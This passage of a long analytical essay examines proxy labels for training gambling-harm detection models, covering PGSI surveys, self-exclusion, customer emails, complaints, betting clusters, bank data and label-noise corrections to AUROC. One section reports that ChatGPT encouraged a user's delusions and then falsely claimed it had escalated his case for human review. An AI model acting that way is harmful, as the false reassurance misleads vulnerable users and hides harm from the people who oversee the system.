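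Asking the customers more questions did help. According to a University of Sydney summary of the study, account data alone reached an AUROC of 0.752. Adding the number of betting accounts each customer held, including those with other companies, raised it to 0.758. Adding their satisfaction with their gambling instead raised it to 0.837, and adding both raised it to 0.850. The summary recommends that operators consider asking short questions like these.

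Part of the large jump from the satisfaction question may arise because customers answered it in the same survey as the PGSI. Someone in a frank or gloomy mood would tend to give worse answers to both, and a person who feels guilty about gambling is unlikely to call it satisfying. The model may therefore be predicting one part of a questionnaire from another. Customers may also answer differently once they know that the operator uses the answer to rate their risk.

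The survey also asked about general life satisfaction, the closest it came to measuring wellbeing. Heirene and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to gambling satisfaction and the number of accounts. Life satisfaction may overlap with these, so the result doesn't prove that life satisfaction is unrelated to the PGSI, but it is consistent with the PGSI measuring something much narrower than wellbeing.

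As with self-exclusion, researchers disagree about how much the amounts of money matter. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2024) studied 1,743 casino players in Britain, Canada and Spain, 27.4% of whom scored 8 or more on the PGSI. Behaviour such as depositing repeatedly in one session, emptying the account and self-excluding mattered more to the predictions than the amounts of money. Models also worked in countries that had contributed no training data, though they did better when some of the data came from the country being tested. Self-exclusion works better as an input, as it is here, than as the label, because the model can learn from the PGSI scores how much weight to give it.

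In 2026, Auer and Griffiths made the same claim about money, but the test they report can't support it. Their full model, which includes money, fits the data worse than the smaller model nested inside it. That cannot happen if researchers fit both models to the same data in the ordinary way, since setting the extra coefficients to zero would turn the full model into the smaller one. The test statistic was negative, but the paper reports it without the minus sign. Auer works for neccton, which has a commercial interest in models that carry over between countries with different incomes.

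Murch, French and Kairouz asked 107 Canadian online gamblers how accurate such a tool should be before it is used. Their answers implied that it should find at least 74% of people with a gambling problem and correctly clear at least 69% of everyone else. Perrot's model for poker players and bettors meets both minimums, at 76% and 78%. Of the 2026 models, a logistic regression was best at finding problem gamblers, but it found only 52% of them, and 77% of the people it flagged had scored below 8. The survey showed the gamblers the two error rates but not how common gambling problems are, so they may not have realised that a tool can meet their standard and still raise mostly false alarms.

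### Rushed and guarded answers

In a 2022 study by Auer and Griffiths, 60 of 1,287 casino players had the maximum screening score of 27, while only eight scored 26. The site had recorded how long each person took, and many of those with the maximum score had apparently clicked "almost always" nine times without reading the questions. When Auer and Griffiths removed the fastest respondents, 945 people remained and only 11 of them scored 27. Without this step, the model would have been trained on dozens of careless responses as if they were the most severe cases in the data.

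They did the same in 2026 and dropped everyone who took less than a minute, which cut 2,130 respondents to 1,611. The number scoring 27 fell from ten to two, and the number scoring zero fell from 677 to 476. This time the rule seems crude, because about 310 of the 519 people it removed had scored between zero and 27, so they had not given the same extreme answer throughout. Many of the zeros could be honest as well, because a person who has never had trouble with gambling can answer all nine questions quickly.

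The cutoff also greatly affects how many respondents remain. A minimum of 30 seconds would have kept 2,069 people and a minimum of 90 seconds only 378. More than half of all respondents took between 60 and 90 seconds, so one minute is at the edge of the normal range. Some of the published counts must be wrong, because the 90-second rule leaves five people with a score of 27 while the more lenient 60-second rule leaves only two. Comparing models trained with and without the fast respondents would show whether the filter removes more noise than information.

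Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious correct answer, catch careless respondents more directly. In *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending*, a survey of customers at a gambling venue, 38 of 268 responses failed them. Only two of the 109 paid volunteers failed them in the Canadian study of detection tools. Customers who answer an operator's survey without being paid may be less attentive.

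Other people read the questions carefully but don't answer truthfully. Auer and Griffiths note that in many places a high-risk rating leads to restrictions, such as losing bonuses, marketing or access to certain games. A customer who suspects the operator will act on her answers has a good reason to choose "never". That reason is strongest for people who play heavily and value their bonuses, so these errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers.

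None of these studies can show how common misreporting is, but their designs differ in how much they encourage it. The casino in the 2022 study offered the PGSI in the "Responsible Gaming" section of its website and did not prompt anyone to take it. People who seek out a gambling test probably want an honest result. They are also more likely to be worried already, which may help explain why 26% of them scored 8 or more. In the French surveys, which the regulator and a university hospital hosted, 7.4% of the poker players and bettors and 0.8% of the lottery players scored 8 or more. These rates are close to those in a national survey, which is mildly reassuring about the sample, although the national survey also relied on self-reports.

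### Shorter questionnaires and questions about behaviour

A shorter questionnaire, such as the Brief Biosocial Gambling Screen, would be easier to give customers. It has three yes-or-no questions, and a single "yes" counts as a sign of a gambling problem. Louderback and colleagues (2021) used it as the label for 1,772 online gamblers and got an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.66, well below any of the PGSI models with a cutoff of 5 or 8. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite a later study of 1,000 online slot players that found no significant correlation between answers to the screen and the players' records, but they also cite research in which the screen adequately detected moderate and severe gambling problems.

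A questionnaire can agree well with other assessments and still be a poor label for training on account data. One likely reason is that the three questions have no "sometimes" option, so a person with one mild symptom gets the same label as a person in crisis. But Louderback's data were also old, from 2005 to 2010, and none of the researchers in these studies gave both questionnaires to the same customers and trained a model on each. The players or the records may therefore explain the weak results as much as the three questions do.

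Another way to bring the label closer to the records is to ask only about behaviour. *Development of the Online Problem Gaming Behavior Index* (Auer, Ricijas and colleagues, 2023) gave 10,000 Croatian online gamblers the PGSI and a new 12-question screen, mostly about what people do when they gamble. Scores on the two were highly correlated. A model would probably predict the behavioural screen more easily, since an operator already knows how long and how late its customers play. For the same reason, the label would add less information. Answers about guilt, debt and health are the hardest to predict from account data, but they are also the ones that would give the operator information it doesn't already have.

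### Choosing the threshold

A regulator or operator may want to find people before they reach a score of 8, so Perrot and colleagues built a model that sorts customers into four classes. They set the moderate class at 5–7 instead of the standard 3–7 because Currie and colleagues (2013) had found the usual low-risk and moderate-risk groups hard to tell apart. These are the results for the 1,472 poker players and bettors in the test sample.

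| PGSI score, past 30 days | People | Model chose the right class | Model chose "problem gambler" | Had ever self-excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 709 | 71% | 13% | 4% |
| 1–4 | 546 | 18% | 28% | 8% |
| 5–7 | 107 | 7% | 52% | 31% |
| 8 or more | 110 | 75% | 75% | 38% |

The model classifies the extremes fairly well but almost never identifies a moderate case. Later papers, including Auer and Griffiths (2026), quote better figures of 84%, 24%, 12% and 85%. Perrot and colleagues got these by looking for explanations for the model's mistakes, such as a person gambling mostly offline, and removing the mistakes they could explain. They did not remove correctly classified people who also gambled mostly offline, so the percentages could only go up.

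The model's trouble with the middle category comes partly from its design. It first flags customers who look like people with a score of 8 or more, and it flagged 383 of the 1,472, over a quarter of the sample. Only the remaining customers could be classified as "moderate". The label also contributes, because changing one answer from "never" to "sometimes" moves a person's score from 4 to 5, and there is no reason to expect their betting to change with it.

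The last column suggests that 5 is a sensible cutoff. People who scored 5–7 were nearly as likely to have ever self-excluded as people who scored 8 or more, and about four times as likely as those who scored 1–4. The column also confirms that the two labels agree only loosely. Of the 146 people in this sample who had ever self-excluded, 29% scored 8 or more, close to PwC's 31%, and 51% scored 5 or more.

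Model performance doesn't clearly favor either threshold. The AUROC was slightly higher at 8 than at 5 in France and slightly lower in Quebec, and Heirene and colleagues had more success at 8. Perrot and colleagues leave the decision to whoever uses the model. A public health agency that wants to prevent harm might choose a low threshold, while a clinician looking for established disorders might choose a high one.

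Auer and Griffiths tried a stricter definition. They argue that some PGSI questions are better indicators of harm than others, although all nine count equally towards the score. They picked out a "greater harm" group from the people who scored 8 or more, based on answers of "almost always" to the questions about feeling one has a problem, damage to health and damage to finances. This group had 44 members in the 2026 study.

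The paper defines the group in two ways. Its methods section requires an answer of "almost always" to all three questions, while its results section requires it for at least one. The second definition must be correct. Only about 1% of the 1,611 respondents, at most 24 people, gave that answer to the question about finances, so the 44 people in the group cannot all have given it to all three. Someone who constantly worries about their gambling but has no health or money problems belongs to the group only under the second definition.

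The group did bet more than other problem gamblers and played longer sessions, averaging 37 minutes compared with 33. Auer and Griffiths take this as a sign that people answered the PGSI truthfully. But the group made fewer deposits in the month, 29 compared with 34, and had fewer failed deposits, although frequent depositing is supposed to indicate chasing losses. With 44 people, either difference could be due to chance.

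A stricter label also leaves very few positive examples to train on. Three of the five models identified 60% of the greater-harm group in the test set, apparently three people out of five, judging by the published percentages. Between 90% and 95% of the people these models flagged were false alarms.

### Best available label or second proxy

Murch, French and Kairouz see the PGSI's main advantage as its reliance on gamblers' own view of their situation, whereas self-exclusion may capture only a small portion of the people who experience harm. Perrot and colleagues consider the PGSI particularly suitable as a "gold standard". They accept that gamblers report their spending poorly, but argue that the PGSI is meant to measure problems, which researchers can only learn about from the people who have them. This is convincing for guilt and worry, but less so for money, where Ruth's bank, or her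 husband if he had the statements, might give a more accurate answer than she would.

Screening scores cause problems as labels when researchers forget that they are answers to a questionnaire. Auer and Griffiths describe the people their model correctly flagged as "actual" problem gamblers, although they know only that these people scored 8 or more. If Ruth plays down her problems and scores 7, but the model flags her anyway, the study counts that as a false alarm, and the next version of the model learns not to flag customers like her.

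For finding people with gambling problems, the PGSI still looks like a better training label than self-exclusion. It includes people who never use the site's safety tools, it measures severity, and its questions cover consequences that operators cannot observe. Its errors also have different causes, so both labels would miss a customer only if that person avoided self-exclusion and also gave misleading answers. But the PGSI is also a proxy, and these studies do not compare models trained on each label against an independent clinical assessment, which would show how good a proxy it is. Perrot's team has begun a further stage of its project, in which clinicians interview some of the gamblers, partly to learn how the PGSI classes relate to a diagnosis and why the model misclassifies some people.

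## Using complaints, customer messages or usage patterns as the label

A screening questionnaire covers only the customers who agree to fill it in. Operators also have customers' emails, chats and betting records, none of which require a survey.

The Gambling Commission tells operators to treat some messages as possible signs of harm. Its examples include frequent complaints about not winning, expressions of anger, requests for bonuses after losses, and remarks about the damage gambling is doing. Ruth's April email asking for a bonus would count if she had just lost money.

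### What customers write before they self-exclude

In *Early detection items and responsible gambling features for online gambling*, Haefeli and colleagues (2011) first asked eight senior employees who read customer emails at three gambling companies which messages pointed to a gambling problem. Their answers fell into seven groups: chasing losses, money trouble, loss of control, family trouble, heavy complaining about results, threats or crime, and poor health.

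The researchers then compared two groups of 150 customers. One group had self-excluded in February 2007 because of gambling problems, and the other had played that month and kept their accounts open. Two coders, who didn't know which group a customer belonged to, classified the 1,008 emails the customers had sent since registering, leaving out any about the self-exclusion. A statistical model based on these codes put 76.6% of cases in the right group.

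The model used five signals: how often a customer wrote, a threatening tone, and the shares of their messages about payments, account administration (such as lost passwords), and reopening an account. Threats were the only one of the staff's seven signs that the model used. Customers rarely wrote openly about their problems, but they wrote often and urgently about small things. The self-excluders were more likely to send the same request several times in a day before anyone could reply. Only someone whose account has been closed can ask to reopen it, so the model may partly be detecting people who had excluded themselves before.

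The 76.6% accuracy covers only customers who had sent an email, who made up 79 of the 150 self-excluders and 59 of the 150 controls. The published percentages fit a model that correctly identified 61 of 78 self-excluders and 44 of 59 controls. Counting the customers who never wrote, that model would identify 41% of the self-excluders and wrongly flag 15 controls, or 10%. If 1.6% of customers self-excluded in a given month, as in Hopfgartner and colleagues' data, about one in 16 flagged customers would be a self-excluder. The true share may be lower, because the researchers chose the signals and measured the accuracy on the same people.

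The label in this study was narrower than self-exclusion alone because it also used the reason customers gave for leaving. Xuan and Shaffer (2009) had used the same kind of label to study how customers of the betting site bwin gambled before closing their accounts because of gambling problems. Using the stated reason removes some of the noise in self-exclusion, but it also makes the test easier. Haefeli and colleagues left out customers who closed their accounts for other reasons, such as dissatisfaction, and their controls had not closed their accounts, so a customer who sent furious emails about a late payment and then left was in neither group. In practice, a model that relies on frequent emails and threats would probably flag many such customers.

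The study also checked one proxy, customer messages, against another, self-exclusion. Messages might predict self-exclusion because both reflect a gambling problem, or because people who readily contact customer service also readily use the site's tools. Haefeli and colleagues acknowledge that problem gamblers who don't self-exclude may write differently from those who do.

In 2015, Haefeli, Lischer and Haeusler ran the same 1,008 emails through software that counts words from psychological dictionaries in English and German. The software classified customers nearly as well as the human coders had. Combining the coders' ratings with the software's scores for words about anger, time and causation worked best. This suggests an operator could screen messages cheaply, but it is not evidence that the messages reveal gambling problems, because the study used the same emails and outcome as before.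 Haeusler worked full-time for bwin's parent company.

### Labels that staff and psychologists assign

An operator can also use its own interventions as the label. *Behavioral characteristics of Internet gamblers who trigger corporate responsible gambling interventions* (Gray et al., 2012) compared 2,066 customers who had triggered a company's responsible gambling alerts with 2,066 who had not but had been customers for as long. Betting intensity distinguished the groups best, especially the number of bets on live sport.

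A link between heavy betting and alerts could arise because heavy betting causes harm, or simply because heavy bettors have more chances to trigger an alert. For example, if a complaint that the games are unfair can trigger an alert, a person who places 5,000 bets has more losing streaks to complain about than a person who places 50. A model trained on the alerts would learn the mixture of harm, complaining and company policy that produced them.

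For *Detecting Gambling Addiction*, Barone, Paleologo and colleagues (2026) had psychologists code customer service chats from Sisal, a large Italian gambling company. The researchers first identified signs of risk in the language of the chats, then trained a model on the coded conversations. They later extended the scheme to four levels of risk. They weighted the signs by emotional intensity and frequency.

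A psychologist's labels improve on self-exclusion in that they don't depend on whether the customer decides to leave. A psychologist can also tell a joke about being broke from a confession. But a psychologist who reads only the chat can miss whatever the customer leaves out. If Ruth politely asks about a missing bonus and doesn't mention the £9,000 she owes, the psychologist may reasonably rate the conversation as low risk, and a model trained to match that rating will make the same mistake.

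### Four steps before a complaint

Harmed customers complain only if they notice the harm, blame the service for it, know where to write, and expect an answer worth the trouble. When they do complain, the complaint seems to be a more direct sign of harm than a pattern of bets, because the customer has said that something is wrong.

People drop out at each step of the complaint process. Ruth might not connect her troubles with gambling, or she might blame herself, so she would have no reason to write to the site. If she does blame the site, she has to find the right address, and a first complaint may not be enough. The Michigan Gaming Control Board accepts a dispute only after the customer has complained to the gambling company and given it at least ten days to respond. The Gibraltar Gambling Commissioner says that under British rules, too, the operator handles a complaint first, and only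 unresolved complaints can go to an outside body.

Small differences at each step compound into a large difference in the label. Suppose two groups of customers are equally large and equally harmed. In the first group, 60% notice the harm, 50% of those blame the site, 50% of those know where to write, and 40% of those think writing is worthwhile, so 6% complain. If each figure is ten percentage points lower in the second group, only 2.4% complain. The site would receive two and a half times as many complaints from the first group.

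The steps also affect what people complain about. A customer who believes that a slot machine is rigged blames the site immediately, whether or not he has a gambling problem, but one who feels guilty about her losses may never blame it.

### A complaint that went nowhere

Allan Brooks got through all four steps. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised the claims were false and tried to report them.

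Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and then that it had flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later, it told him the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation.

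Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, reported severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He wrote again, asking for the safety or legal team, and got a general message about chatbot errors that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down, and a third attempt was no more successful.

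One case can't show how often this happens, but it adds a fifth step to the list, since someone at the company also has to record the complaint correctly. If the support team filed Brooks's first email as a question about personalisation, a model trained on those files would be trained on a wrong label. Brooks also had nothing to complain about while he believed what ChatGPT told him, so a label based on complaints would have marked the most harmful weeks as trouble-free. The conversations were more informative. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

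### Estimating reports that nobody made

City governments have a similar problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees and flooded streets. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. Researchers have found two ways to tell these explanations apart without a full count of the problems.

The first uses duplicate reports. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) reason that once one report has established that a problem exists, the rate of further reports shows how readily people report it. Their basic estimate is the number of further reports divided by the total time during which people could have made them.

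A city can use repeat reports of the same fallen trees to estimate how likely a tree is to go unreported. Suppose residents report three fallen trees, and inspectors arrive 10, 20 and 10 days after the first report of each. If four more reports of these trees come in during those 40 days in total, the reporting rate is 4/40, or 0.1 per tree per day. If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, the average wait between a tree falling and the first report is 1/0.1, or ten days. The chance that nobody reports a tree that lies there for ten days is e<sup>−0.1 × 10</sup>, or about 37%.

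Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waits 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers and pavements, the estimated delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more White residents tended to report faster. The raw number of reported problems per tree did not indicate how quickly an area reported them, and if anything was slightly lower in areas that reported faster.

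The second method uses reports from neighbouring areas. If every area around yours reports a flood after a storm and yours doesn't, your area probably flooded too. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, built a model in which adjacent areas tend to be both flooded or both dry, and each flooded area sends a report with some probability. It assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen.

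Let q be the chance that an area flooded, judging by its neighbours, and r the chance that someone reports a flood there if one happens. If no report arrives, the chance that the area flooded anyway is q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)]. With q at 0.8 and r at 0.3, this is 74%. With q at 0.1 and the same r, it is 7%. The chance of an unreported flood therefore varies between areas, and a missing report is weaker evidence that an area stayed dry where people rarely report floods.

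The researchers fitted the model to flood reports from the first hours after Hurricane Ida hit New York in 2021, then predicted which areas would report later. One version used a single reporting rate for the whole city, and another let the rate vary with the area's population, income, race and other characteristics. Both versions reached an AUROC of 0.68, so letting the rate vary did not improve the predictions on this test. Two simpler methods reached 0.63 and 0.65.

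But later reports are also a proxy, with the same gaps as the earlier ones. The researchers also simulated floods, so they knew which areas had really flooded, and varied the reporting rate between areas. Among areas with no reports, the version with varying rates reached an AUROC of 0.64, while the single-rate version reached 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the researchers picked 100 areas with no reports for inspection after the real storm, the version with varying rates came closer to giving non-White residents and people without a high school diploma their share of the inspections.

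Neither method transfers easily to gambling or chatbots. Many people can walk past the same fallen tree, but Brooks was the only person in his conversation. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. Ruth's husband could also report, but his report would hardly be independent of hers. Relatives' reports may still help track harm across a population. Sweden uses calls to its gambling helpline, including those from people close to gamblers, as a rough measure of harm, according to *Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention*.

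Applied to gambling, the second method would need an equivalent of neighbouring streets. The obvious choice is customers who gamble in similar ways, but this assumes that similar play means similar harm, which the label should help to test. The assumption that there are no false reports also fails, since people without a gambling problem complain too.

### Labels made from the bets themselves

An operator can label every customer, including those who never contact it, by how they play. The simplest way is to set a rule, such as flagging anyone who places more than 100 bets a week. *Online Gambling*, a draft European standard, lists the minimum set of behaviours operators should analyse but gives no thresholds for intervention, so anyone who turns the list into a label has to choose the cutoffs.

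In *Unmasking Risky Habits*, Sándor and Bakó (2024) tried to avoid leaving this decision to the researcher. They took public records of bets on SatoshiDice, a Bitcoin gambling site, from five periods in 2012 and 2013, and used an algorithm called k-means to sort the players into groups. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each player to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Two groups fitted the data best. The typical "intensive" player placed between 62 and 303 bets in a week, depending on the period, and the typical casual player placed between six and nine.

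Sándor and Bakó labelled the intensive group as showing signs of problem gambling. They grouped players by their activity on days four to ten, then trained models to predict the label from activity on days one to three. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.74 on a measure where guessing would score between 0.06 and 0.17.

The method appealed to Sándor and Bakó partly because it covers people who would never complain or self-exclude. But the label and the inputs are largely the same measures, such as the number of bets, the number of sessions and the size of the largest bet, taken a few days apart. The models mostly learned that people who bet heavily in their first three days go on betting heavily for the next seven, which would be just as true if the betting harmed none of them.

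Taking the inputs and the label from separate periods avoids the worst form of circularity. If a label means "more than 100 bets this week" and the model's inputs include this week's bets, it can reach an AUROC of 1 by learning that rule. With separate periods, a high score shows that betting habits are stable, which an operator may want to know, but not whether they are harmful. Someone who lost all their savings in the first three days and stopped would even count as a negative case despite the harm, because they placed no bets in the following week.

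K-means also relies on the researcher's judgement. It will divide any set of customers into groups, even if none of them has a problem, and the groups depend on which measures the researcher supplies. Sándor and Bakó acknowledge that they had no follow-up to check whether the intensive players were problem gamblers. Nobody could have asked the players, because the Bitcoin records contain no personal information.

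Researchers can make such a check when they know who the customers are. Delfabbro and colleagues describe a study by Adami and colleagues in which one group of customers bet more often and more intensively, with stakes that rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. A higher proportion of this group reported gambling problems, which the betting data alone could not have shown.

### What a bank statement adds

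Bank records show spending across many gambling sites, which operators' own data do not. Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Across the Bettor-Verse*, analysed a year of transactions from about a million users of a British credit-scoring service. The median gambler among them had paid two gambling businesses.

Bank records also miss some gambling. In *Gambling among indebted individuals*, a Finnish study of people seeking to consolidate their debts, 55.8% of participants had gambling transactions in the past year, while 78.2% of the general population reported gambling in a survey. The study partly attributes the difference to cash, which many people use in slot machines, and to scratch cards bought in supermarkets, which look like groceries on a bank statement.

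Zendle and Newall (2024), in *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm*, compared gambling spending with PGSI scores for 424 people in Britain who had gambled in the past year and agreed to share their bank data. Those who scored zero spent an average of £16.41 a month on gambling after withdrawals, while those who scored 5 or more spent £208.91. Spending was therefore a good guide to whether a person had any sign of a problem, but it was much weaker at separating mild problems from serious ones. Among people who scored above zero, the total they paid in and the total they withdrew each predicted higher scores, but the amount they lost, which is the difference between the two, did not.

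Zendle and Newall also considered the British government's proposal to check whether customers can afford their gambling, starting at losses of £125 a month. They concluded that the checks would rarely affect people without gambling-related harm. A fixed threshold can still miss people harmed by smaller losses. Suppose Ruth has £180 a month left after living costs and loses £110 of it, while another customer has £2,000 left and loses £150. Ruth has lost 61% of her spare money and the other customer 7.5%, but a £125 threshold flags only the other customer. A model trained on that label would learn to flag customers like the second one rather than customers like Ruth. The Gambling Commission warns that many operators have set their thresholds too high compared with what most people can spend on leisure.

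The evidence that income matters is less clear than this example suggests. If the same loss harmed poorer people more, then among people who gamble equally heavily, those with higher incomes should have lower PGSI scores. Zendle and Newall found no clear link between income and how severe the problems were among people who scored above zero. But their sample may have been too small to detect one, and income is only a rough guide to how much money people have left after rent and debt payments.

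Murphy (2026), in *On gamblers' use of language*, linked the bank data of 4,000 British adults to their PGSI scores and their written answers to open questions about gambling and money. Adding the written answers to the bank data improved predictions of PGSI scores. Because the survey asked everyone these questions, people could describe a problem without having to blame a gambling company or find its address. But someone who conceals a problem on the PGSI may well conceal it in the written answers too.

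## Estimating how wrong the labels are

Self-exclusion, complaints and betting thresholds all miss some people whose gambling harms them and flag some whose gambling does not. Two error rates describe these mistakes: α, the share of labelled people who are not harmed, and β, the share of unlabelled people who are. So α is one minus the label's precision, while β depends on the label's recall and how common harm is.

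This example assumes that 1,000 of 10,000 gamblers (10%) are harmed, meaning that they would score 8 or more on the PGSI. In PwC's survey, self-exclusion had a recall of about 20% and a precision of 31%. So 200 of the harmed gamblers have excluded themselves, and they make up 31% of about 645 self-excluders. The other 445 self-excluders are not harmed, so the share of self-excluders who are not harmed is α = 445/645 = 0.69. The remaining 800 harmed gamblers are among the 9,355 who have not excluded themselves, so the share of that group who are harmed is β = 800/9,355 = 0.086.

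### What the errors do to the AUROC

A researcher who has only the label can test a model only against the label. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved how the result of that test relates to the model's true AUROC, which is the one it would get against actual harm:

AUROC on the label = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

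The formula assumes that labelling errors depend only on whether a person is harmed. Harmed people who self-exclude must be like a random sample of all harmed people, and the same must hold for unharmed people.

To prove this, let A be the true AUROC. The AUROC on the label is the chance that the model scores a random labelled person above a random unlabelled one. These pairs come in four kinds, and the third column gives each kind's share in the example.

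| Labelled person | Unlabelled person | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Not harmed | (1 − α)(1 − β) = 28% | A |
| Harmed | Harmed | (1 − α)β = 3% | ½ |
| Not harmed | Not harmed | α(1 − β) = 63% | ½ |
| Not harmed | Harmed | αβ = 6% | 1 − A |

If both people are harmed, or neither is, nothing distinguishes the labelled person, so the model ranks that person higher half the time. Multiplying the chance in each of the four cases by that case's share and adding the results gives the formula, because the αβ terms cancel.

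In the example, a perfect detector of harm (A = 1) would score 0.31 × 0.914 + ½ × (0.027 + 0.631), or about 0.61, on the label. A more realistic model with a true AUROC of 0.83 would score 0.57. The assumed base rate makes little difference to the perfect detector's score, which is the ceiling. If harm were rarer, β would shrink towards zero, but α would stay at 0.69 as long as the precision is 31%, so the ceiling cannot exceed 1 − 0.69/2 = 0.655 at any base rate.

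Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula shows that the errors multiply a model's advantage over guessing by 1 − α − β, which is 0.22 here. If harm is more common among labelled people than unlabelled people, this factor is positive, and the model with the higher AUROC on the label also has the higher true AUROC. A developer can therefore choose between models without knowing α or β. Menon and colleagues checked this by flipping labels at random in several datasets and testing the trained models on correct labels. In a dataset of spam emails, flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones reduced the AUROC only from 0.975 to 0.951.

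Errors in the label make differences between models harder to detect. True AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.75 fall to 0.574 and 0.556 when measured against the label, and detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 20 times as many people. Accuracy and precision lack this protection, so a model can improve its accuracy on the label while getting worse at finding harm.

### Why an AUROC of 0.75 needs explaining

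The British Columbia model reached an AUROC of 0.75 on self-exclusion, well above the ceiling of 0.655. The other self-exclusion models, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.79, also exceed it. If the formula and the error rates both held for these models, even perfect detection of harm would not produce AUROCs this high.

One explanation is that their labels were more accurate than PwC's. The table below uses several error rates, two of them calculated directly from PwC's counts.

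| Assumption | α | β | Ceiling on the label | True AUROC needed to score 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 gamblers above | 0.69 | 0.086 | 0.61 | Impossible |
| PwC's counts, harm means PGSI 8 or more | 0.69 | 0.053 | 0.63 | Impossible |
| PwC's counts, harm means PGSI 3 or more | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Precision of 74%, β from the second row | 0.26 | 0.053 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The 74% comes from the survey of people in British Columbia's own self-exclusion programme. Even with labels that accurate, the model would need a true AUROC of 0.86, slightly better than any of the models trained directly on PGSI scores. With a lower PGSI threshold, 0.75 is possible in principle, but only if the detector is nearly perfect.

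Errors in the PGSI don't account for the whole gap either. In its original validation, the worst result was missing 38% of harmed people. If it missed that share in both groups, the label's real precision would be 50% rather than 31%, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 0.61 to 0.68.

The other explanation is that the model partly learned who self-excludes for reasons unrelated to harm. In 63% of the pairs in the example, neither person is harmed, and the formula assumes that the model does no better than chance on these pairs. But a model can beat chance if unharmed self-excluders share some habit, such as playing casino games or often changing their limits. To reach 0.75 with these error rates, even a model that always ranked harmed people above unharmed people would have to rank the self-excluder higher in about 70% of the pairs where neither person is harmed.

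Both explanations are probably partly right, but the comparison is too rough to show how much each contributes. PwC asked British gamblers whether they had ever excluded themselves from any operator, while the Canadian researchers used the records of a single site. Some people in PwC's survey may have forgotten an exclusion or confused it with a shorter break. The Canadian AUROC may also be somewhat too high, because the data include time when some customers were blocked.

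### When the errors depend on the person

When labelling errors depend on a person's features, models can exceed the ceiling, but they can also rank people in the wrong order. As before, let c be the chance that a harmed customer self-excludes and d the chance that an unharmed one does. A model can rank customers correctly by risk if c and d are the same for everyone. The invented figures below show how the ranking can go wrong if they differ.

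| | Chance of harm | Self-excludes if harmed | Self-excludes if not harmed | Chance of self-excluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports bettor | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Casino player | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |

A model that predicts self-exclusion perfectly will rate the casino player as more than twice as risky as the sports bettor, although the sports bettor is two and a half times as likely to be harmed.

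*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) covers the case where harmed and unharmed people with the same features are equally likely to get the wrong label, and this happens less than half the time. A model with enough data can then still tell who is more likely than not to be harmed, though it may fail at thresholds other than 50%. Self-exclusion doesn't meet these conditions, since the label is wrong for 80% of harmed people and about 5% of the rest.

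For ranking, they require that errors depend on a person's features only through the risk of harm. Errors must also be most common near a risk of 50% and become rarer as the risk approaches 0% or 100%, with a further restriction on how the two kinds of error differ. These conditions describe tired annotators reasonably well, since they make mistakes mainly on hard cases, but they fit self-exclusion poorly because two people at equal risk can differ in whether they know the tool exists, whether a partner has found out, and which games they play.

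A researcher who knew each person's chance of getting a label could correct for these differences. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) estimates this chance from the data, and its method often worked well even with random errors added to the estimates. But the method assumes that every labelled person is a true positive, so it would need further changes to work with labels that have a precision of 31%.

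### Checking a sample of people

The most direct way to estimate α and β is to give a reference measure to a sample of customers. The sample has to include unlabelled customers, because a survey of self-excluders alone can estimate α but not β. Sampling the two groups separately also helps, because a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 gamblers would contain only about 26 self-excluders.

If the operator instead surveyed 200 self-excluders and 200 other customers, and everyone answered, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for α and four for β. Because β applies to 9,355 people, a range of 4.7% to 12.4% means between about 440 and 1,160 harmed people without a label, so the label's recall could be anywhere from 15% to 31%. When harm is rare, most of the survey budget should go to people without the label.

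This method assumes that the people who answer are like the people who don't. PwC received replies from 6.5% of the 160,000 customers it invited. Of those who replied, 49% had played casino games in the past year, compared with 14% of the operators' customers, and 21% were under 30, compared with 35%. PwC had invited only active customers, which explains some of the difference. A researcher can find such differences by comparing respondents with the operators' records, and can then give underrepresented groups more weight. But the researcher can't tell from the records whether customers with a gambling problem were less willing to reply than others of the same age who play the same games.

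The method also treats the reference measure as correct, so if a self-excluder plays down her problems on the PGSI, the method counts her label as an error.

### Reading the error rates off the predictions

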